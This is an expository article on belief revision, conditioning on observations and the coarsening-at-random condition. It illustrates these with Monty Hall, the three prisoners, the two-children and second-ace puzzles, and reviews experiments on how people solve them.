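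The alarm panel also violates the update postulates. U5, the counterpart of R7, again only rules out believing ¬q after p1 ∧ p2. U6 requires the belief in q, because under U6 two observations lead to the same beliefs if each would make the agent believe the other. Observing p1 makes her believe p1 ∧ p2, and observing p1 ∧ p2 makes her believe p1, so both observations would have to lead to the same belief about the sprinklers.

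Update has another well-known weakness, which does not come from UPD4. *Generalized Update* (Boutilier 1995) describes an agent who dips litmus paper into a beaker to find out whether the liquid is an acid or a base. The paper turns blue, which indicates a base. But update carries forward every possibility she started with, so she must still allow that the beaker held an acid and that something extraordinary happened, such as a failed test or a switch of the contents.

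In this case she needs to know only that the paper is blue. She cannot use this fact properly because the prior that Friedman and Halpern associate with update does not compare runs with different starting points. Boutilier solves the problem by ranking the starting point, the event and its outcome, and adding the three ranks. Hunter and Delgrande (2014), in *Iterated Belief Change Due to Actions and Observations*, translate each observation into a condition on the agent's initial beliefs. In their extended version of the example, the paper might be ordinary white paper, and it stays white when she dips it. If she applies the observation to her initial beliefs, she can conclude that it was never litmus paper.

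### Accepted statements and false observations

A defender of AGM can reply that K ∗ φ was never meant to describe the effect of observing φ. In Gärdenfors's interpretation, a belief set contains the statements that the agent accepts as true, and she revises by φ only once she has come to accept φ. The traveller who sees the weather report comes to accept both that it is raining in Boston and that the lodge has television. She should therefore revise by the conjunction of these two statements, and R4 no longer applies, because the conjunction contradicts her initial belief that the lodge had no television. Similarly, an agent who sees only the first floor on the alarm panel should revise by p1 ∧ p2 ∧ q.

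This reply protects the postulates, but the agent must still work out what to accept, and to do that she needs to know how the observation came about. Friedman and Halpern point out that what she accepts depends in complicated ways on what she already believes. They imagine a scientist who believes that heavy objects fall faster than light ones. She drops a 5-kilogram textbook and a 500-milligram novel from the tower of Pisa and sees them land together, but she will probably not give up her theory after one trial.

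Some observations also have effects that no accepted statement about the world can express. In the variant of the lost keys example where the colleague's report only makes it less plausible that the keys are in the car, the agent accepts nothing new except that the keys are not at home, but she would now need stronger evidence to believe they are in the car.

Boutilier and colleagues model the observations directly and allow them to be false. In their example, an agent asks someone's salary, which she believes is $30,000, $40,000 or $50,000, all equally plausible. She expects an answer $20,000 too high (surprise 0). An answer $10,000 too high has surprise 1, the true figure has surprise 2, and any other answer has surprise 3. As before, a world's rank rises by the surprise of each answer in that world.

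Suppose the answers to two surveys are $60,000 and $70,000. For a salary of $30,000 the surprises are 3 and 3, for $40,000 they are 0 and 3, and for $50,000 they are 1 and 0. The totals are 6, 3 and 1, so she believes that the salary is $50,000. Both answers are false, and she could learn nothing from their conjunction because it is a contradiction. But the history leads her to a definite belief, because she knows how the answers depend on the salary.

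In this model even R2 can fail, and repetition can matter. Boutilier and colleagues describe another case, where most people who earn $100,000 or more do not answer, and people who earn $90,000 are more likely to claim $100,000 than people who earn that much. If the claim has surprise 3 when it is true and 2 when it is false, the total surprise after m repetitions is 3m if it is true and 2m if it is false, so she disbelieves the claim more firmly each time she hears it.

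To prevent this, they require that observing φ be less surprising in every world where φ is true than in any world where it is false. An agent who does not already believe ¬φ will then believe φ after observing it once. If she does believe ¬φ, observing φ enough times will persuade her of φ, as long as some further series of observations could make φ plausible to her.

If we assume nothing about how observations depend on the facts, only one restriction on an agent's beliefs remains. After any history, there must be some set of possible next observations such that she believes a claim now exactly when she would believe it after every observation in the set. Boutilier and colleagues prove that the beliefs given by any ranking of runs satisfy this restriction, and that any assignment of beliefs to histories that satisfies it comes from some ranking of runs. The traveller satisfies it even though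 she violates R4, because the only observation she expects is hearing nothing from Boston, which would leave her beliefs unchanged.

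## What does the condition become for probabilities?

When the traveller observes rain in Boston, her probability that the lodge has television rises from 0.1 to 1, or to only 0.5 if a friend might have telephoned with the news. With probabilities, we can calculate how much of such a change comes from the rain itself and how much from observing it.

Let h be the agent's history and E the conjunction of the statements in it. For any two hypotheses φ and ψ about the world,

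Pr(φ | h) / Pr(ψ | h) = [Pr(φ | E) / Pr(ψ | E)] × [Pr(h | φ ∧ E) / Pr(h | ψ ∧ E)],

as long as no denominator is zero. To derive this, recall that observations are accurate, so E is true in every run with history h. The runs where φ is true and she has history h are therefore the runs where φ, E and h all hold, which gives

Pr(φ ∧ h) = Pr(φ ∧ E) × Pr(h | φ ∧ E).

The same equation holds for ψ. Dividing the equation for φ by the one for ψ cancels Pr(h) from the odds on the left and Pr(E) from the odds on the right, which gives the identity.

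An agent who conditions only on the facts she observed gets the odds given E. The other factor accounts for her having observed them, by comparing how likely she was to have this history under φ and under ψ, given in both cases that everything she observed is true.

Given rain, the odds of television to no television are 1 to 9. The television report has probability 1 and the friend's call has probability 1/9, so the traveller's observation multiplies these odds by 1/(1/9) = 9 and makes them even. If she watches only half the time, the factor is 4.5, the odds become 1 to 2, and the probability of television is 1/3. If nobody would have called, the denominator of the factor is 0 and her observation rules out "no television".

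She needs only the ratio of the two likelihoods. If a power cut made the television report and the telephone call each a hundred times less likely, hearing about the rain would be far more surprising but would support television exactly as much as before.

Rankings obey the same identity with differences in place of ratios:

κ(φ | h) − κ(ψ | h) = [κ(φ | E) − κ(ψ | E)] + [κ(h | φ ∧ E) − κ(h | ψ ∧ E)].

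This is why the colleague's vague report about the lost keys moved the car ahead of the office. The office had been ahead by 1, but the report was more surprising by 3 if the keys were in the office than if they were in the car.

### Coarsening at random

Conditioning on h as well as E leaves the odds of φ to ψ unchanged if h is as likely given φ ∧ E as given ψ ∧ E. For this to hold for every pair of hypotheses, h must be equally likely in every possible world where E is true. Statisticians call this condition coarsening at random, or CAR. Daniel Heitjan and Donald Rubin introduced it in 1991 for data that only narrow down a value, such as an age recorded as "30 to 40".

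In *An Algorithmic and a Geometric Characterization of Coarsening At Random*, Gill and Grünwald (2007) describe a process that generates a world and a coarsening mechanism that then replaces it with a set of worlds containing it. The statistician sees only the set. The mechanism is the observation process, and the set contains the worlds where the observed statement is true.

Grünwald and Halpern list four equivalent forms of the condition in a theorem they credit to Gill, van der Laan and Robins's *Coarsening at random* (1997). Let h have positive probability, and let w and w′ be any worlds of positive probability where E is true.

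- Pr(w | h) = Pr(w | E). The agent gives each world the same probability whether she conditions on the history or on the conjunction.
- Given E, whether w is the actual world is independent of whether her history is h.
- Pr(h | w) = Pr(h | E). The history is as likely in each world as it is on average over the worlds where E is true.
- Pr(h | w) = Pr(h | w′). The history is equally likely in any two of these worlds.

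The step from equal likelihoods to equal posteriors is short. Suppose h has the same probability a in every possible world where E is true. Since h cannot occur in any other world, adding up over these worlds gives Pr(h) = a × Pr(E). Then

Pr(w | h) = Pr(w) × Pr(h | w) / Pr(h) = Pr(w) × a / (a × Pr(E)) = Pr(w | E).

Conversely, if the posteriors are equal, then Pr(h | w) = Pr(w | h) × Pr(h) / Pr(w) = Pr(h) / Pr(E), which is the same for every w.

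Grünwald and Halpern state the theorem for a single observation, but the argument requires only that h implies E, so it covers histories of any length. In a shorter conference version of their paper, they remark that their results extend easily to several observations.

Despite the words "at random" in its name, CAR can hold even when what the agent observes depends on the facts. Jaeger (2011), in *Ignorability in Statistical and Probabilistic Inference*, gives the example of a patient who may have two medical tests. The doctor always does the first test, and does the second only if the first is positive. If the first is negative, the doctor skips the second whether it would have been positive or negative, so the observation "first test negative, second not done" has probability 1 in both worlds that fit it. Each of the other two possible observations fits only one world, so CAR holds for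 them automatically. CAR holds in this example because the doctor's decision depends only on the first result, which is always part of the observation.

CAR would fail if the doctor also ordered the second test for some patients with a negative first result because they looked ill. Suppose she did this for half of those whose second test would be positive and a tenth of those whose second test would be negative. The observation "first test negative, second not done" would then have probability 0.5 if the second test would be positive and 0.9 if it would be negative. The missing test would therefore be evidence that its result would have been negative, with a likelihood ratio of 1.8.

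CAR can also hold for one observation and fail for another. Suppose the traveller's friend always calls when it rains in Boston and the lodge has no television, and never calls otherwise. The traveller then hears of any rain in Boston whether or not the lodge has a television, so she can condition on the rain alone. But she can hear that Boston is dry only from television, so if she hears this, she can also infer that the lodge has one. If she hears nothing, she can infer that Boston is dry and the lodge has no television.

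Jaeger points out that the original definitions by Rubin and Heitjan concern only the observation actually made. This is enough to justify conditioning on the fact in that case. An agent who wants to condition on the fact no matter what she observes needs CAR to hold for every possible observation. Grünwald and Halpern use "CAR" in this stronger sense.

### What changes when likelihoods have to sum to one

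In any world, the probabilities of the possible observations must sum to 1. As Gill and Grünwald explain, an observation process that satisfies CAR is therefore equivalent to assigning one number to each observation so that, in every world, the numbers for the true observations sum to 1. Rankings have no such restriction, since many incompatible observations can all have surprise 0.

In the lost-keys example, four of the seven possible statements are true in each of the three worlds. If a colleague picks one of these four with equal probability, each statement has probability 1/4 wherever it is true, and CAR holds. If he never says "at home", then when the keys are at home he picks one of the three remaining true statements, each with probability 1/3. "Not in the car" then has probability 1/3 if the keys are at home and 1/4 if they are at the office, so CAR fails, and hearing the statement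 favours home over the office by 4 to 3. In the ranking, by contrast, removing "at home" does not change the ranks for the other statements.

Because of the same restriction, it matters how the definition treats worlds of probability zero. Jaeger (2005), in *Ignorability for categorical data*, distinguishes weak CAR, which requires equal likelihoods only in worlds of positive probability, from strong CAR, which requires them in every world. One of his examples can be applied to the keys. Suppose the agent is certain that the keys are not at the office and gives home and the car probability 1/2 each. If the keys are at home, she hears "not in the car" with probability 2/3. If they are in the car, she hears "not at home" with probability 2/3. In either case, she hears nothing new with probability 1/3.

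Weak CAR holds here, and she can safely condition on what she hears. But all three statements would also be true if the keys were at the office. Strong CAR would require her to hear them with probabilities 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3 in that world, which sum to 5/3, more than 1. So no observation process can have these likelihoods in all three worlds, and an agent who thought the keys might be at the office could not rely on CAR with the same numbers.

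Gill and colleagues had claimed that strong CAR was equivalent to equal posteriors. Jaeger shows that equal posteriors are instead equivalent to weak CAR, and traces the mistake to using Bayes's rule with a condition of probability zero. The definition has continued to cause difficulty, and *On Causal Inference for the Survivor Function* (2025) addresses several inconsistencies in how researchers have characterized CAR when studying the time until a patient dies or a treatment fails.

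Asking how the agent came to observe a fact does not lead to a regress in which we must also ask how she came to have her history. A run includes its history, so the probability that she has history h is 1 in a run with history h and 0 in every other run. CAR therefore always holds in the space of runs, and Jaeger concludes that no further space is necessary.

### Estimating frequencies

Statisticians usually want to estimate an unknown frequency from many cases, and for this CAR is not quite enough. Suppose a researcher writes to ten lodges to find out what share θ of the lodges in a region have television. Each owner replies with probability r, whether or not the lodge has one. Six reply, and three of these have television. The probability of this particular set of answers is

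θ³(1 − θ)³ × r⁶(1 − r)⁴.

The part with θ comes from the facts the researcher learned, and the part with r comes from the observation process. If any value of θ could go with any value of r, she can ignore the part with r when she compares values of θ, and her best estimate of θ is 1/2. But suppose she knows that the reply rate in each region equals the share of lodges with television, because both rise with the region's wealth. Then r = θ, the formula becomes θ⁹(1 − θ)⁷, and the best estimate is 9/16. The four missing replies now count as evidence about television, even though no owner's decision to reply depends on having a television.

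Jaeger separates the two assumptions that justify ignoring the observation process here. CAR makes the formula split into these two parts. Parameter distinctness, the assumption that any θ can go with any r, makes the second part irrelevant to θ. Whether CAR holds depends on what we count as part of the world. If a world includes the value of θ, a reply is more likely in worlds where θ is high, so CAR itself fails.

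Farewell, Daniel and Seaman (2021) prove a more general version of the split in *Missing at random*. They compare two models, each covering the facts and the process that leaves some of them unobserved. If both models satisfy the missing-data version of CAR, the ratio of their likelihoods is the product of a ratio for the facts and a ratio for the process. The odds identity always splits into two factors, but without CAR its second factor can also depend on the facts. Pr(h | φ ∧ E) is an average over the worlds where φ and E are true, so it depends on how likely φ makes each of those worlds.

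### Same beliefs, same order, same numbers

CAR requires the agent to have the same probabilities given the history as given the conjunction. REV4 requires only that she rank all hypotheses in the same order in both cases, and for some purposes it might be enough that she has the same beliefs.

Suppose two worlds have probabilities 0.7 and 0.3 given E, and h has probability 0.45 in the first and 0.7 in the second. Multiplying gives 0.315 and 0.21, which sum to 0.525, so the probabilities given h are 0.6 and 0.4. CAR fails, but every comparison stays the same because the first world is still more probable.

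If believing something means finding it more likely than not, she also keeps her belief that the first world is actual. But if it means giving it a probability above 0.65, she believes this given E but not given h. This cannot happen with rankings, where the order alone determines what she believes. The numbers also matter for decisions, since a bet that costs 0.65 and pays 1 if the first world is actual is worth taking at a probability of 0.7 but not at 0.6.

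An agent can also keep her beliefs while the order changes:

| World | Probability given E | Probability of h in this world | Probability given h |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| C | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

In this example, given either E or h, a statement is more likely than not exactly when it is true in world A. She therefore believes the same things either way, but the order of B and C by probability is reversed. If she later learns that A is not the actual world, she will believe C instead of B.

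As the agent compares more hypotheses, preserving the order of their probabilities comes closer to preserving the probabilities themselves. If two hypotheses are equally probable given E, preserving the order requires them to be equally probable given h. In Grünwald and Halpern's disease example, all the worlds that fit E are equally likely given E, so they must also be equally likely given h. This fixes their probabilities, so preserving the order is the same as CAR in that example.

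Even when the worlds are unequally probable, adding a few coin tosses ensures that if h and E put the hypotheses in the same order, they also give the worlds nearly the same probabilities. Suppose the agent with the worlds at 0.7 and 0.3 also has hypotheses about ten tosses of a fair coin, which are unrelated to the two worlds and to h. Pick any 666 of the 1,024 possible sequences of tosses. The hypothesis that one of them occurs has a probability of about 0.65 given either E or h. It is less probable than the first world given E but more probable given h, so the order changes. If the order of all the hypotheses stayed the same, the probability of each world would differ by less than 1/1,024 between h and E.

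### Histories with several observations

It is tempting to check a history by checking each observation separately. This can go wrong in both directions.

Suppose the traveller wants to know whether two villages, Upper and Lower, share a radio transmitter or have one each. She considers these two possibilities equally likely, whatever the weather. A transmitter works all evening with probability 1/2 and otherwise fails, and separate transmitters fail independently. She listens for Upper's weather report at six and Lower's at seven. It is snowing in both villages. The table gives the probability of each history in the two worlds with snow in both.

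| What she hears | Shared transmitter | Separate transmitters |
|---|---|---|
| snow in Upper, then snow in Lower | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| snow in Upper, then nothing | 0 | 1/4 |
| nothing, then snow in Lower | 0 | 1/4 |
| nothing either time | 1/2 | 1/4 |

At six, she hears about the snow in Upper with probability 1/2 whether or not the villages share a transmitter, so this report alone leaves the odds even. The same is true of the report from Lower alone. But she is twice as likely to hear both reports if the transmitter is shared, so hearing both raises the odds of sharing to 2 to 1, a probability of 2/3. Someone who learned only that it was snowing in both villages would still have even odds.

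The extra information comes from how the two observations are related. Once she has heard from Upper, she is certain to hear from Lower if the two share a transmitter, and has an even chance if they do not. A check of the second observation therefore has to take the first into account.

Individual observations can also mislead when the whole history does not. Suppose a walker in fog is equally likely to be on the north trail or the south trail. Both trails have the same two signs, one correctly saying that the bridge is closed and the other correctly saying that the hut is open. On the north trail, she notices the bridge sign with probability 0.2 and the hut sign, further on, with probability 0.5. On the south trail, the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.2. On either trail, noticing one sign does not affect her chance of noticing the other.

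After she sees the bridge sign, the odds of north to south are 2 to 5, so the north trail has probability 2/7, or about 0.29. If she then sees the hut sign, the likelihoods are 0.2 × 0.5 on the north trail and 0.5 × 0.2 on the south trail, both 0.1, so the odds are even again. Conditioning on the two facts would have left her at 1/2 the whole time, which is wrong after the first sign but right once she has seen the second. The error matters if she has to choose a direction before she sees the second sign. It would also remain if she passed the second sign without noticing it, since the likelihoods would then be 0.1 and 0.4.

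For a general rule, we can write the probability of a history as a product with one factor for each step:

Pr(h | w) = Pr(o1 | w) × Pr(o2 | w, o1) × ... × Pr(om | w, o1, ..., om−1).

Each factor is the probability that she makes the next observation, given the world and her observations so far. If each factor has the same value in all possible worlds where E is true, so does their product, and CAR holds for the whole history. With the two transmitters, the second factor is 1 in one world and 1/2 in the other, and no other factor offsets the difference, so CAR fails. Equal factors are not necessary, however. With the two signs, both factors differ between the trails, but their product is the same, so CAR still holds.

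If the agent wants conditioning on the facts to give the right answer after every observation, CAR must hold for the history up to each step. The probability of each of these histories must then be the same in all the relevant worlds. The factor for a step is the probability of the history up to that step divided by the probability of the history before it, so the factor must also be the same in all those worlds.

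Checking each observation separately is enough if the observations are also independent of each other within every possible world where E is true, because earlier observations then don't change the factors. The transmitter example does not meet this condition because the two reports depend on each other when the villages share a transmitter.

Gill and colleagues describe a general procedure, randomized monotone coarsening, that always satisfies CAR. At each step, an experimenter either stops or asks a yes-or-no question about the world and records the answer. Her choices may be random and may depend on the earlier answers, but on nothing else about the world. The earlier answers are the same in every world that fits the final record, so each choice has the same probability in all of them. The doctor with the two medical tests follows such a procedure.

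However, Gill and colleagues also show that CAR can hold when the process uses information that the agent never receives. Suppose the owner's colleague knows where the lost keys are and tosses a fair coin to decide which of the two wrong places to rule out. He then says "not at home" with probability 1/2 whether the keys are at the office or in the car, and the same holds for the other two statements. His choice depends on where the keys are, but the owner can condition on what he says without accounting for how he chose it.

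## Why do Monty Hall and similar puzzles violate it?

The host in the Monty Hall problem behaves much like the colleague who tosses a coin to decide which wrong place to rule out. The host knows which of three doors hides the car, and he opens a door with a goat. But he may not open the door the contestant has already chosen, and this extra rule is enough to make coarsening at random (CAR) fail.

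### Monty Hall

Suppose the car is equally likely to be behind each door, the contestant chooses door 1, and the host opens door 3 to show a goat. He offers to let her switch to door 2. She has observed that the car is not behind door 3. Conditioning on this fact gives doors 1 and 2 probability 1/2 each, so she seems to have no reason to switch. Grünwald and Halpern call this naive conditioning, and conditioning in the space of runs sophisticated conditioning.

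If the car is behind door 2, the host has to open door 3. If it is behind door 1, he can open either of the other doors. Let q be the probability that he opens door 3 in that case.

| Where the car is | Host opens door 2 | Host opens door 3 |
|---|---|---|
| door 1 | 1 − q | q |
| door 2 | 0 | 1 |
| door 3 | 1 | 0 |

Each row has a prior probability of 1/3, so

Pr(car behind door 1 | host opens door 3) = (q/3) / (q/3 + 1/3) = q / (1 + q).

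If the host tosses a coin whenever he has a choice, q is 1/2 and the car is behind door 1 with probability 1/3, so the contestant doubles her chances by switching. The naive answer of 1/2 is right only if q is 1, meaning that the host always opens door 3 when the car is behind door 1. But such a host opens door 2 only when the car is behind door 3. If the contestant saw him open door 2, she would know that her own door had a goat, whereas naive conditioning would still give it a 1/2 chance of having the car.

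She can see that something is wrong with the naive answer even if she knows nothing about q. Her probability for door 1 is 1/3 before the host opens a door. If it were going to rise to 1/2 whichever door he opened, she could predict the increase and should already have made it. He opens door 3 with probability (1 + q)/3, and the correct probability for door 1 is then q/(1 + q). He opens door 2 with probability (2 − q)/3, and the correct probability for door 1 is then (1 − q)/(2 − q). The weighted average is q/3 + (1 − q)/3, or 1/3, for every value of q, so she cannot predict an increase.

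Other hosts might follow different rules. In each row of the next table, the contestant chooses door 1 and then sees a goat behind door 3.

| What the host does | Chance of this if the car is behind door 1 | Chance of this if the car is behind door 2 | Probability that the car is behind door 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| shows a goat behind another door, tossing a coin if he has a choice | 1/2 | 1 | 1/3 |
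| shows a goat behind another door, preferring door 3 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| shows a goat behind another door, preferring door 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| opens door 2 or 3 at random, not knowing where the car is | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| opens another door, at random, only if she has chosen the car | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |

A host who does not know where the car is might have revealed it by accident. His showing a goat is therefore some evidence that she chose the car, and it raises her probability of having done so from 1/3 to 1/2. The host in the last row wants to keep the car, so he offers a switch only to contestants who would win it by staying. *Tversky and Kahneman's Cognitive Illusions* notes that the real Monty Hall played several variations on his show, so the rules have to be part of the puzzle.

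The biostatistician Steve Selvin posed the problem in two letters to *The American Statistician* in 1975. It became famous in 1990, when Marilyn vos Savant told readers of her column in *Parade* that the contestant should switch. About 10,000 of them wrote to the magazine, most to say she was wrong.

People who agree that the contestant should switch still disagree about why. The simplest argument is that someone who always switches wins whenever her first choice was wrong, which happens two times in three. Gill (2010), in *The Monty Hall Problem is not a Probability Puzzle*, points out that this is the strategy's overall chance of winning, not the chance after the host has opened door 3. If the host opens door 3 whenever he can, a contestant who always switches still wins two times in three overall, but she wins only half the time after he opens door 3 and every time after he opens door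 2. According to Gill, Selvin's first letter listed all the assumptions needed to calculate the probability after a particular door opens, but only the solution in his second letter used them all, apparently without Selvin noticing the difference.

In 1991 Morgan and three colleagues criticized vos Savant for not calculating this conditional probability. Their analysis assumed only that the car was equally likely to be behind each door. Gill expresses their result as odds. After the host opens door 3, the odds of winning by switching against winning by staying are 1 to q. Switching is therefore never worse than staying, though the exact probability of winning depends on the host's habits.

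A contestant who doesn't know q might regard all values from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Once the host opens door 3, she should give more weight to high values of q, because a host who favours that door is more likely to open it. Averaging q/(1 + q) with these weights gives exactly 1/3, as it does for any prior that treats the two doors alike. Equal weights would wrongly give 1 − ln 2, or about 0.31. Gill reports that Morgan and colleagues made an error about this case, which went unnoticed until two Wikipedia editors, Hogbin and Nijdam, pointed it out in 2010.

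If the contestant compares doors by probability, the standard puzzle violates the no-extra-information condition because doors 1 and 2 are equally likely given the fact that the prize is not behind door 3, but not given the observation that the host opened door 3. If the contestant uses plausibility rankings and the host tosses a coin when he could open either door, doors 1 and 2 tie in both cases, since neither of his choices would be surprising. The observation breaks the tie only if it would be surprising for the host to open door 3 when he could have opened door 2.

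Bridge players use the same reasoning and call it restricted choice. Suppose the opponents, West and East, hold four spades between them: the king, queen, three and two. West has played the two and the three, and East has played the king. East therefore started with either the king alone or the king and queen. Before play, the probability was 6.22% for the king alone and 6.78% for both cards. But with both cards, East could equally well have played the queen. If East would have played the king half the time, the 6.78% falls to 3.39%, and the probability that East still has the queen is 3.39 / (6.22 + 3.39), or about 35%.

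### Three prisoners

The three-prisoners problem, which Martin Gardner published in *Scientific American* in 1959, has the same structure. The governor has pardoned one of three prisoners, a, b and c, at random, and the other two will die. Prisoner a asks the jailer to name one of b and c who will die, arguing that the answer cannot tell him anything about his own chances because at least one of them is certain to die. The jailer names b. Prisoner a then conditions on b dying and finds that his chance of survival has risen from 1/3 to 1/2.

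The pardon corresponds to the car, prisoner a to the contestant's door, and the prisoner the jailer names to the door the host opens. If q is the probability that the jailer names b when both b and c will die, a's chance of survival after hearing "b" is q/(1 + q). If the jailer tosses a coin in that case (q = 1/2), a's chance stays at 1/3 and c's rises to 2/3, as in Monty Hall.

Prisoner a knew that he would hear a name but not which one, and the name can matter. Grünwald and Halpern consider a jailer who says "c" only when he cannot truthfully say "b". If this jailer says "c", then b must have the pardon, so a knows that he will die.

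Even a jailer who tosses a coin can give prisoner a information about his own chances if the prisoners' chances were unequal at the start. Suppose a and b each had a 1/4 chance of the pardon and c had a 1/2 chance. If the jailer names b, the odds of a's pardon against c's are 1/4 × 1/2 to 1/2 × 1, or 1 to 4, so a's chance falls from 1/4 to 1/5. Naive conditioning would raise it to 1/3. If the jailer names c, a's chance rises to 1/3, but naive conditioning would give 1/2.

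Prisoner a could instead have asked, "Will b die?" A truthful jailer says yes if either a or c has the pardon, so naive conditioning is correct. If all three prisoners were equally likely to be pardoned, a's chance of survival is now 1/2. Prisoner a learns the same fact about b as before, but this time he risked hearing that b would live, which would have meant his own death.

### Two children

Gardner also asked about a Mr. Smith who has two children, at least one of them a boy. What is the probability that both are boys? Scientific American's *Math Puzzle* gives the usual answer. The possible families, with the older child listed first, are boy–boy, boy–girl and girl–boy. They are equally likely, so the answer is 1/3. This is naive conditioning on the fact that at least one child is a boy.

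Suppose Smith himself tells us that he has at least one boy. He would certainly say this if he had two boys, and he would say it with probability r if he had one child of each sex. Two boys have a prior probability of 1/4 and a mixed pair has 1/2, so the probability of two boys after his statement is

(1/4) / (1/4 + r/2) = 1 / (1 + 2r).

If we asked him whether he had a boy and he answered truthfully, r is 1 and the probability is 1/3. If he thought of one of his children at random and told us that child's sex, r is 1/2 and the probability is 1/2. Gardner originally gave 1/3 but later accepted that the question was ambiguous for this reason.

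Bar-Hillel and Falk (1982), in *Some teasers concerning conditional probabilities*, discuss a version in which we meet Smith walking with a boy he introduces as his son. If Smith picked a child at random for the walk, the other child is a boy with probability 1/2. If fathers in his culture always take a son when they have one, the probability is 1/3. They conclude that the probability space should represent both the outcome and the experiment that produced it.

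When vos Savant discussed a similar puzzle, she asked readers with exactly two children, at least one of them a boy, to report the sexes of both. Of 17,946 responses, 35.9% reported two boys. Her survey invited every such family to reply, which corresponds to r = 1, so we should expect a figure near 1/3. If she had instead asked each reader to pick one child at random, and kept only the families where that child was a boy, about half of those families would have had two boys.

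Suppose Smith says that one of his two children is a boy born on a Tuesday. If birth days are independent and equally likely, the chance that at least one boy was born on a Tuesday is 13/49 in a family with two boys and 7/49 in a family with one. Naive conditioning therefore gives two boys a probability of (1/4 × 13/49) / (1/4 × 13/49 + 1/2 × 7/49) = 13/27, or about 0.48. Including the day of the week raises the probability from 1/3, even though the day seems irrelevant.

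Learning that Smith has a boy born on a Tuesday raises the probability that both of his two children are boys above 1/3 if we asked him whether he had such a boy, because a father of two boys is almost twice as likely to say yes as a father of one. But if we asked only whether he had a boy, and he said yes, then chose one of his boys and told us the day that boy was born, he would say "Tuesday" with probability 1/7 whether he had one boy or two, so the probability stays at 1/3. If he instead chose one of his children at random and told us the child's sex and day of birth, he would say "a boy, born on a Tuesday" with probability 1/7 if he had two boys and 1/14 if he had one. The probability of two boys is then 1/2.

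A name can have the same effect. *Variations on the two-child problem* (2023) discusses the claim that the probability of two boys is about 1/2 given that one child is a boy named Adam. If each boy has the name independently with probability p, naive conditioning gives (2 − p)/(4 − p), which is 0.499 when p = 0.01. The paper points out that the usual answers, with or without the name, depend on a tacit assumption about how we obtained the information.

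The statistics blog post *Hype about conditional probability puzzles* makes the same complaint about the Tuesday version, which it attributes to a man called Foshee. We learn that Foshee says he has a boy born on a Tuesday, so we need a model of what else he might have said. The post objects that such puzzles hide some of their most important parts.

### The second ace

The next puzzle, which goes back to a 1965 article by John Freund, involves two successive statements, so it directly tests whether we can replace a history with its conjunction. A player draws two cards from a pack of four: the ace and the two of spades, and the ace and the two of hearts. She says, "I have an ace." Then she says, "I have the ace of spades." How likely is it that she has both aces?

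Five of the six possible hands contain an ace. If she was certain to make the first statement whenever it was true, a listener should now assign a probability of 1/5 to her having both aces. The conjunction of the two statements is equivalent to the second alone, because anyone with the ace of spades has an ace. Three hands contain the ace of spades, so conditioning on the conjunction gives 1/3.

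The suit of her ace seems irrelevant, yet learning it has raised the probability from 1/5 to 1/3. If she had said "I have the ace of hearts", conditioning on the conjunction would also have given 1/3. A listener who reasons this way can therefore predict, after the first statement, that their probability will rise to 1/3 whichever suit she names. This is the same inconsistency as in Monty Hall.

To resolve it, we need to know how the player chose her second statement. The table gives the chance that it is "I have the ace of spades" under three processes.

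| Hand | Names one of her aces at random | Answers "Do you have the ace of spades?" | Names one of her two cards at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| both aces | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| ace of spades, two of spades | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| ace of spades, two of hearts | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Probability of both aces | 1/5 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

If she names one of her aces at random, conditioning on the history gives 1/5 and conditioning on the conjunction gives 1/3. Naming the suit then provides no information about whether she has a second ace, as the listener expected. If she instead answers a direct question about whether she has the ace of spades, a yes raises the probability from 1/5 to 1/3, and a no lowers it to 0, since she must then have the ace of hearts and a two.

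More generally, if a player with both aces names spades with probability s, the probability that she has both after she names spades is s/(s + 2). Naive conditioning is correct for this statement only when s is 1. In that case she names hearts only if she does not have the ace of spades, so a listener who hears "I have the ace of hearts" knows that she does not have both aces.

Replacing the history with the conjunction also discards the evidence that the first statement gives about the process that produced the second. A listener who hears only "I have the ace of spades" may not know whether the player was naming an ace or naming any card. If the player has already said "I have an ace", it is more natural to assume that she is now specifying which one. The conjunction loses this evidence because the first statement is logically redundant given the second.

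Joseph Halpern and Mark Tuttle discussed the puzzle in 1993. They argued that the listener has conditioned in the wrong space, using the six hands instead of the runs. Glenn Shafer had given the same diagnosis in 1985, and Grünwald and Halpern adopt it.

### What people do in experiments

*Why Humans Fail in Solving the Monty Hall Dilemma* (Saenen, Heyvaert and colleagues, 2018) reviews 26 articles published between 2000 and early 2018, most reporting experiments with students. It cites cross-cultural research in which between 79% and 87% of people stayed with their first door. In one study from 1995, only 13% of 228 participants switched. Most people also think the two remaining doors are equally likely to have the prize.

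The belief that the two doors are equally likely cannot explain why so many people stay, because it gives no reason to prefer either door. Tubau, Aguilar-Lleyda and Johnson (2015), in *Reasoning and choice in the Monty Hall Dilemma (MHD)*, attribute the preference partly to regret, since people find it more painful to lose after switching than after staying. They describe an experiment that tested this preference with a simplified game in which nobody opened a door, so players did not have to infer anything from the host's behaviour. Players chose between their first option and both of the others together. Over ten rounds they switched 58% of the time, compared with 41% in the standard game. Only 8 of the 20 players in the simplified game switched more than 70% of the time, although switching gave them two options instead of one.

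Experimenters have found several ways to make people switch more often:

- *More doors.* In two experiments, with 32 and 61 students, some participants had 100 boxes, of which 98 were opened to leave only their own and one other. Between 30% and 50% of them still preferred their own box. Those who switched generally judged the two boxes equally likely.
- *Practice.* People switch more often after repeated rounds, but most continue to stay in many of them. After about 250 rounds, only one of 17 participants in one study could describe the best strategy, and even that person did not clearly understand why it worked.
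- *Incentives and company.* Tubau and colleagues consider larger rewards the most effective way to increase switching. Saenen and colleagues also list competition and communication between players, which one experiment varied among 93 students over 40 rounds.

None of the studies that Tubau and colleagues found on repeated play showed an improvement in people's explicit probability judgements. Guided explanations produced modest improvements. Players can learn from their results that switching wins more often than staying, without learning how the host's choice depends on where the prize is. Pigeons also learn to switch, and in one comparison they did so more reliably than people.

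The judgement that each remaining door has probability 1/2 is therefore better evidence of naive conditioning than the decision to stay. But people could also reach it by counting the remaining doors and dividing the probability equally among them. With three equally likely doors, both methods give 1/2. They give different answers in the version of the three-prisoners problem with unequal chances. After the jailer names b, counting gives a 1/2 chance of survival, naive conditioning gives 1/3, and conditioning on the jailer's answer gives 1/5.

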